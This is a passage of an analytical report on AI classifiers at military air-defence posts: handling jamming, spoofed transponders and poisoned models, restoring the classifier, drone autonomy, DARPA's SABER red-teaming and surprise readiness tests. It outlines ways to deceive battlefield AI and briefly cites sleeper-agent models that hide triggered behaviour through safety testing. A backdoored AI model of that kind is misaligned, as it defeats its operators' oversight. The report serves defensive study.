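Suppose about 100 objects pass the post each night, of which five on average are light aircraft. If the software sounds an alarm when it counts 12 or more light aircraft in a night, chance alone will set it off once or twice a year. Ten drones disguised as light aircraft would almost certainly trigger it if they came on the same night. Two would trigger it only about 3% of the time, so an enemy who knows about the alarm can send two a night.

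A sensor that works on a different physical principle is a stronger check, because a false transponder doesn't change the sound of an engine. According to CSIS, a Zvook acoustic station costs around $500 and can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away, and the result usually appears on Ukrainian forces' shared map within 12 seconds. With a 12-second delay, a drone flying at 50 metres per second towards a station beside the depot would arrive about 84 seconds after appearing on the map. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second, which the station can detect up to 6.9 kilometres away, would leave the crew about 16 seconds. Stations further out would give more warning.

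Zvook also shows how a backup can lose its independence. Ukraine keeps many radars switched off because their signals invite attack, and turns them on mainly in response to acoustic alerts. There, radar can check a false alarm from the microphones, but not an aircraft they missed. One faulty remote update could also affect every station at once. An enemy may attack several sensors together. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for a research programme on attacking military AI, tells prospective attackers in its exercises to consider effects on multiple sensors.

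Nathaniel Bastian runs that programme, SABER, at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight points where an enemy could attack an AI system, including the surroundings, the sensors, the links that carry their data, the stored training data and the model itself. The post's input checks cover only the sensors and the data arriving from them. If an enemy has poisoned the model, it can give wrong answers even when the data is good, and input checks would not detect this. The crew could catch the error only by comparing the model's answers with an identification made another way.

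When the input alarm sounds, the post may be able to keep using the classifier. If the transponders are the problem and the classifier can run without them, the software can leave them out, notify the crew and require a second sensor before any launch. If nobody can tell which source is false, manual mode is safer. How well crews would use such alarms is uncertain, and false alarms would cause problems too, as they did for the airline pilots who switched off their terrain warnings.

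### Bringing the AI back

At half past ten the link returns, and the crew will want the full classifier back immediately. The software should first confirm that the link has been stable for several minutes, because otherwise an enemy could keep the crew changing modes by switching a jammer on and off. The software should also announce the link's return as clearly as it announced the loss, and never switch back to the full classifier during an engagement.

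If the failure came from corrupted data or a damaged model, a stable link does not show that the classifier is working again. The technician should reload the model from a clean copy kept offline and test it on recordings of known objects. The classifier can then run in the background while the crew keeps identifying objects, so that they can compare its answers with their own before relying on it.

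To be 95% confident that the classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time, a crew needs about 300 correct marks in a row. At twenty objects an hour, the comparison takes 15 hours. Checking against recordings is much faster, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to record.

Even a long test can miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people play the attacker. The clean copy is therefore more important than the test, but how far it can be trusted depends on the security of the supplier who made it.

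The crew also has to start trusting the classifier again. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which trust recovered slowly after automation failed. After systematic faults, operators lost trust until they understood the pattern and learned to work around it. The post's commander should therefore tell the crew what went wrong as well as that the system is back, because otherwise they may ignore correct marks for weeks.

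The table shows which failures each measure covers, and what the advice to use it rests on.

| Measure | Link lost | Model lost | Data corrupted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered communications plan | Yes, unless the links share a weakness | No | No | Engineering judgement |
| Local model | Yes | After a crash, but not if the force withdraws the same model | No | Judgement and some field use |
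| Second supplier | No | Yes, if its model is ready | Only if its model makes different mistakes | Judgement and the replacement of Claude |
| Watching for abnormal inputs | No | No | Large or clumsy deceptions | Judgement |
| Announcing the mode | Yes | Yes | Only after something detects the problem | An autopilot experiment and accidents |
| Visible raw data | For the post's own sensors | Yes | If some of the data are still true | An experiment with air traffic controllers |
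| Firing limits | Reduce harm | Reduce harm | Only after something detects the problem | Judgement and accidents |
| Checks before restoring | Prevent repeated switching | Yes | Partly | Judgement |

### Should the machine carry on alone?

Suppose the post also has interceptor drones, which the technician flies by radio. If the enemy jams the radio, the technician can no longer control them. Software on board the drones could finish the attack, or the post could rely on people and equipment that can still work together without the AI, such as its missiles and manual mode. People disagree about which should come first.

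The case for onboard autonomy is that it already works in Ukraine. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto a target in the camera image and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. One pilot said he could not otherwise have hit what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Some of these systems were in thousands of drones by November 2025. In June 2026, the New York Times reported that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November (Varenikova, 2026).

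How much the software helps is less certain. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a think tank's finding that AI raised the odds of hitting a target "three- or four-fold". For comparison, Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* gives a success rate of about 20–30% for strike missions with first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. The figure comes from Jakub Jajcay, who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team and described the experience in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

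For a success rate to rise from 25% to 75%, two of every three missions that now fail would have to succeed. Jajcay's drones also had broken parts, which target-locking software can't fix, so a threefold gain across all his missions seems unlikely. The think tank may have counted only the drones that got close to a target.

Pilots and manufacturers also disagree about how good the software is. CSIS reports that a Ukrainian system called ZIR can hit targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. He may have used a different system or an earlier version.

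American prototypes also had trouble. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a trial in Alaska where five companies tested drones and radios against simulated jamming. Several at first struggled to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature, but they improved over the four days.

The main objection to onboard autonomy is that it lets a drone keep working without its link but doesn't protect it from corrupted data. CSIS says that decoys, camouflage, fog and darkness, among other things, can confuse target recognition. If the link is down, nobody can correct the drone's mistake. An enemy can exploit this, and Bastian plans to test a similar attack on a drone, in which the red team cuts off or hijacks the human's control and then feeds the software false data. Jamming would then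 help the attacker by removing the person most likely to notice the deception.

The drone also can't respond to a change of orders. ZIR can operate by itself up to three kilometres away. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in two minutes, long enough for soldiers to surrender or a civilian car to pull up beside a truck. The pilot who hit the apparent tank said his software had learned to recognise vehicles such as cars and motorcycles and adjusted its aim to them. That helps when his aim is slightly off, but it might also redirect the drone to the wrong vehicle.

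These risks are greatest when software also chooses the target. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) recounts a drone engineer's claim that ten quadcopters with no link to any operator killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The operators learned what the drones had hit only by sending other drones to look. The article describes his account as the only evidence of such killings. If it is true, nobody was watching when the drones chose whom to kill, so an investigator would have little evidence to work with if they had killed civilians.

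Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to the same article. A drone that has lost its link cannot meet that requirement unless verification before the loss counts. The law doesn't settle the matter, as states are still negotiating at the United Nations and have no binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. The directive would therefore cover an interceptor at an American post, but not a classifier that only advised the crew. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive and name a person accountable for each engagement that relies on AI.

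A crew may be too small or too slow to take over from the AI, and a person who approves everything adds little. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI. This is a serious objection to nominal human approval, but a weaker one to manual mode, in which the crew has no AI to defer to.

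Forces can also protect the link between drone and operator from jamming. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, about seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone. Both sides import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, so a force that switches to fibre to reduce its vulnerability to jamming becomes more vulnerable to a cable shortage.

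Russia has improved navigation as well. *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Jamming satellite signals will therefore stop fewer attackers, leaving the post's crew more to identify and shoot down.

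None of this evidence compares the two answers in the same unit under the same jamming. The evidence is much stronger for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen than for letting the drone choose the target. Ukraine was using the technology in roughly this way as of June 2026. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still flew drones by hand until the last part of the attack, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily.

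The post could reasonably follow the same rule. Its interceptor may continue towards an object that the crew identified as an attack drone before losing the link, provided that the object's speed and course still match. If they don't, the interceptor must not pick a new target and should fly somewhere safe and come down. The missiles, which could hit an aircraft with people on board, still need the commander's decision. Varenikova notes that more autonomous interceptors could launch automatically after radar detects an attack. That would bring back much of the danger of Patriot's automatic mode, although an interceptor drone that hit the wrong target might do less damage than a missile.

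### Testing whether AI can withstand attack

Whether onboard autonomy is a good answer depends partly on how easily an enemy can fool it in the field, and researchers know little about that. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, about the earlier GARD programme, noted that new attacks needed less and less knowledge of the system and were increasingly effective against defences. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

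SABER is meant to find out, using a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team combines physical tricks, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. (SABER's documents call this combination "PACE", which is unrelated to the communications plan.) SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the two-year schedule: four months of planning, nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles, nine months attacking drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons.

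Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. An attack that is more damaging, or faster or cheaper to create, gives a higher *R*. The team aims to raise *R* by 20% by the third of the four experiments in each exercise.

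A higher *R* wouldn't necessarily mean that the AI was easier to disrupt severely. Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and manages 12 under attack, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and all three weights are equal, *R* is about 1.88. Cutting time and cost by about 27% each would raise *R* to the target of 2.25, but the vehicle would still average 12 kilometres an hour, so a commander would need to see *P* separately.

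SABER's scope is also narrower than the post's problem. The programme studies attacks that affect the AI itself, so it excludes jamming that only cuts a link. Its main measures are how fast the vehicle drives and how often the drone completes its mission without direct human control. These could indicate how easily an enemy can mislead the interceptor's software, but not how well three people would cope afterwards.

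SABER has not published any results yet. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware's work, which includes field tests, should therefore continue into 2028.

Simulation may find some weaknesses sooner. *White paper* (2026) proposes adapting OpenSBT, a program that automatically searches for situations where driving software fails. Its developers and the car-parts maker DENSO have tried it on automatic emergency braking. The adapted version would look for combinations of jamming and spoofing that make a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. It could find only failures that the simulation was realistic enough to produce.

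## How do armed forces prepare and test for losing AI?

SABER will measure what an attack does to the AI, but a force that expects to lose its AI also has to train its people for the loss and test how well they work without it. American and international rules deal at some length with training people to use AI, and the American rules with testing the equipment, but they hardly address whether a unit can work without AI.

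### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to be current.

The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in what a weapon can do and the rules for using it. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The weapon must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, lost communications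 and faulty interaction between people and machines.

None of this requires a unit to show that it can do its job with the AI switched off. The directive does require clear procedures for turning functions off, but testing those would show only whether the operator can follow them, not what the crew does afterward. The directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from hitting the wrong target, so a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operators intended must stop or prompt them for more input. A launcher at the fuel depot that shut down safely under jamming would meet that requirement even as the drones continued to attack.

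Whether the directive covers the post's classifier is debatable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat decision-support systems as outside the directive. But the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. A classifier built into the launcher's controls would probably fall under that definition, while one on a distant server that only sends marks might not. CSIS argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, which would settle the question.

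NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require "rigorous" tests of whether the AI is robust, but it sets no number of trials or pass mark and leaves the detailed guidance to other Pentagon offices.

International texts also concentrate on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative from 2023. Under its training clause, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should make sure users understand what a system can and can't do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

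The provisional text of May 2025 from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The only reliable way to detect automation bias is to give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it, so a state that took the word "detect" seriously would have to test its crews as well as teach them. But the wording also lets a state choose to mitigate the bias instead, and a lecture might count as doing so.

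Over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the group's March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Such a standard covers who controls a working weapon and wouldn't set how well a crew must perform once the AI has stopped.

Britain's principal policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). *Principles into Practice* describes it as requiring suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand how a system behaves and where its limits are. This is a duty to train people to use the system, and an operator who can explain when a classifier becomes unreliable might still be unable to sort twenty objects by hand.

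### Maps, compasses and stars

Armed forces have much more experience preparing for the loss of satellite navigation than for the loss of AI. The US Army's record suggests that a fallback skill can easily disappear even when everyone agrees it matters.

In 2018 the Army removed land navigation from the Basic Leader Course, which soldiers must take to become sergeants, to make room for more classroom teaching. *Most Army Squads Falling Short on Infantry Skills, Reports Find* (2019) reported that young sergeants in most infantry and close-combat units could not do basic land navigation. Many of them had probably taken the course before the change, so the old version can't have been enough either.

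The Army then tried bringing land navigation back. In October 2022 a senior enlisted leader said between 40% and 60% of soldiers in the trial had failed, Coffee or Die Magazine reported. To pass, they had to reach three of four points using a map, compass and protractor. An Army spokesman said the sample was very small and some of the soldiers hadn't navigated this way since their initial training.

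His second point is more worrying than the failure rate. *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024) lists land navigation among the tasks that active units should train every year and reserve units every other year. If that rule already applied in 2022, some units were evidently not following it. One likely reason is that commanders often don't have time to train soldiers to work by hand when technology fails, according to an article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal.

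Trujillo describes a more successful class at Fort Bliss, Texas, in August 2024, the first there to complete the restored course without GPS. The soldiers started at three in the morning, in rain that kept wiping the marks off their maps, and 98% passed. An instructor said that some students had never learned to plot points, while others had forgotten how. The evidence on skill fade suggests that these two problems call for different remedies, but one course had to deal with both.

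The 98% is hard to compare with the results from 2022 because the soldiers at Fort Bliss walked the course in teams. Suppose half of all soldiers can navigate, and a team of five succeeds if at least one member can. The chance that none of the five can navigate is one in 32, so about 97% of teams would succeed even if nobody had learned anything. Soldiers often move in small teams, so the test is realistic in that respect, but it doesn't show how a team would perform after losing its only good navigator.

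The US Army still trains soldiers to navigate with a map and compass. Torres (2025), in *3-2 Land Navigation*, photographed soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment plotting points on a map in Germany in August 2025. Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reported on 3 December that the Army was putting new emphasis on these skills because soldiers may lose both GPS and radio on future battlefields.

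The US Navy made a similar reversal in 2015, when its academy resumed lessons in celestial navigation about a decade after dropping them. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the height of stars above the horizon, and can usually work out the ship's position to within a mile or two. This is much less accurate than GPS, but a single good sight would have exposed the error on the *Royal Majesty*, which was about 14 miles off its track some hours before it ran aground. An enemy can't jam the method, but it doesn't work when cloud hides the stars. Officers who had only a few lessons at the academy may also be unable to take a sight six years later.

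Armies and navies taught map reading and navigation by the stars for generations before GPS, so they had instructors, manuals and a standard to return to. Most fallbacks for AI lack that advantage. Some of what a classifier does may have no manual method, and a force would have to invent one before it could train anybody.

### Exercises under jamming

Military planners expect to lose communications as well. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told a conference in 2023 that forces should assume communications will fail in places (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). Matt Farmer, an Army doctrine analyst, expected communications to be degraded for the next five to seven years and wanted some operations to become less centralised.

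Exercises that jam real signals are hard to arrange. Albon reports that any American test that interferes with GPS or communications needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The air ambulance crash in New Mexico during jamming exercises illustrates why civil authorities are concerned, though investigators haven't said whether jamming was to blame.

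The drone trial in Alaska in June 2025 was the first time most of the five companies had flown their systems outside a laboratory. The organisers, from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, wanted to see whether engineers could fix a failure overnight and return with something better. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, wants engineers and soldiers to test together in the field "all the time". More trials like this would improve the drones, but they wouldn't show how a unit performs after its drones fail, because they test the companies and their prototypes.

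Armed forces can rehearse losing an AI model much more easily than losing GPS, because they can unplug a server without a radio licence and without affecting nearby airliners. If they seldom do, it is more likely because they lack time or are reluctant to give up a useful tool for a day than because they lack permission.

### A test that would measure readiness

To test the post at the fuel depot properly, a commander would let its crews work with the classifier for several months while it was nearly always right. Then, during an ordinary busy session on a date the crew didn't know, the classifier would either stop working or start marking objects incorrectly. For comparison, other crews who had been identifying objects by hand all along would face the same traffic.

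The surprise matters because noticing the failure is part of the job. Suppose crews notice half of all silent failures and deal successfully with 90% of those, or 45% of the total. They would score 90% in a drill that begins with the announcement "the classifier is now unreliable".

Announcing a test also inflates a unit's results in other ways. People revise beforehand, the commander puts his best operators on shift, and somebody clears away the routine work. The Fort Bliss class had map-reading lessons just before it went out into the rain. That is a sensible way to teach, but it gives little evidence of how many of those soldiers could have found their way on an ordinary day.

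The test needs the months of reliable service because a crew in its first week would still be checking every mark. It also needs the radio calls and paperwork, because a crew with nothing else to do would probably catch nearly every failure.

Without the manual crews, a commander can't tell what he has lost to automation from what he would have lost anyway. They are also the part of the test he would be most tempted to cut, because they have to stay away from the classifier for months. Suppose 60 objects pass during the test, with these invented results.

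| Crew | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| With a working classifier | 57 |
| Always by hand | 48 |
| Classifier removed, with warning | 45 |
| Classifier corrupted, without warning | 36 |

The total loss is 21 objects. Even well-practised crews lose nine of those when they work by hand, and only more people or a better fallback would recover them. Three are probably lost because skills have faded, so practice should help. The last nine are lost because the crew notices the corruption late or not at all, and to recover those the post needs better displays or training with failures. A commander who saw only the figures of 57 and 36 might spend his whole budget on practice and recover three objects.

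Each test should record at least the time to notice the fault, the time to recover, errors and output. The time to notice runs from the start of the fault to the first sign that somebody doubts the marks, such as a question or an extra check. The time to recover runs from that sign until the crew works as well as the manual crews. Errors must include both correct marks that the crew rejected and wrong marks that it accepted. Tests should also record output, meaning the number of objects the crew dealt with, because a crew can make few errors by identifying very little.

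The safest place to plant wrong marks on a crew's screen is a simulator, and nobody should do it at a post that is guarding a real depot. The crew should visit the simulator regularly, with most sessions passing without incident, so that they can't tell when the test will come. Somebody outside the unit should choose the date, since a commander whose career depends on the result has a reason to reveal it. Even then, the crew will know they are in a simulator and will probably be a little more alert than on watch. The test would therefore still overstate their performance somewhat, but much less than an announced drill would.

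### How many tests are enough?

Suppose every crew passes. How confident the force can be depends on how many tests it ran. If a crew fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit is about

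3 ÷ *n*.

A force therefore needs about 60 failure-free tests to show a failure rate below 5%. The table gives the exact limits, which are lower than 3 ÷ *n* when there are few tests.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The tests must be independent, and a crew that has been surprised once will expect it again, so the force needs about 60 crews, each tested once. A force with 50 batteries and four crews in each has 200 crews, so this is feasible. If a test takes two hours and involves three crew members and two instructors, 60 tests take 600 working hours. But total loss, wrong marks and partial failure need separate tests, so showing a rate below 5% for each would take 180 tests and nearly every crew in the force.

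The standard is also hard for good units to meet. A unit with a true failure rate of 2%, comfortably below the limit, has only about a 30% chance of completing 60 tests without a failure. The force can still support the same claim with one failure in about 93 tests or two in about 124. It should set the number of tests in advance so that it isn't tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

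Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer tests. If crews fail half the time, as people did in several of the experiments where the automation failed only once, the chance that the first five crews all pass is about 3%. A force that has never tested its crews this way could start with five surprise tests, which would very likely expose a weakness that large. Recording how long each crew takes to notice the failure also gives more information per test than recording only whether it passes. If those times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds across crews, testing 16 crews is enough to estimate the average to within about 20 seconds either way. However, the average doesn't show how slow the slowest crew is, and that crew may be on duty when the AI fails.

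Published exercises fall well short of 60. All six Portuguese bridge teams eventually detected the false satellite position, but six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The soldiers at Fort Bliss passed in teams, so team-mates' results are not independent. If 50 soldiers had walked in ten teams, the exercise would have produced closer to ten independent results than 50, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. There are no published results for the times when soldiers in Scarlet Dragon worked without some of their algorithms. No force appears to have published a surprise test of crews who had relied on an AI for months.

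The American directive wouldn't necessarily produce one. Before the Pentagon fields the autonomous weapons that need its most senior approval, officials must verify that the interfaces and training let people exercise proper judgement. At that point nobody has used the weapon long enough to become complacent or rusty. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from that review, and some future version of the depot's interceptors might be among them. The general duties to test and train still apply to these weapons.

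After fielding a weapon, the services must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that went through the senior review, they must also watch for changes in how people use them. A crew that has gradually stopped checking could count as such a change, but the directive doesn't mention this, and a programme office that monitors software logs may miss it.

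Model updates also limit how long some test results stay valid. The directive requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon's software quickly, and a force at war may well change its classifier every few weeks. Tests of how well a crew works by hand remain valid across versions until the skill fades. But a new version may fail in ways that look different on the screen, so even if crews noticed the old version's mistakes in all 60 tests, that would be weak evidence that they would notice the new one's.
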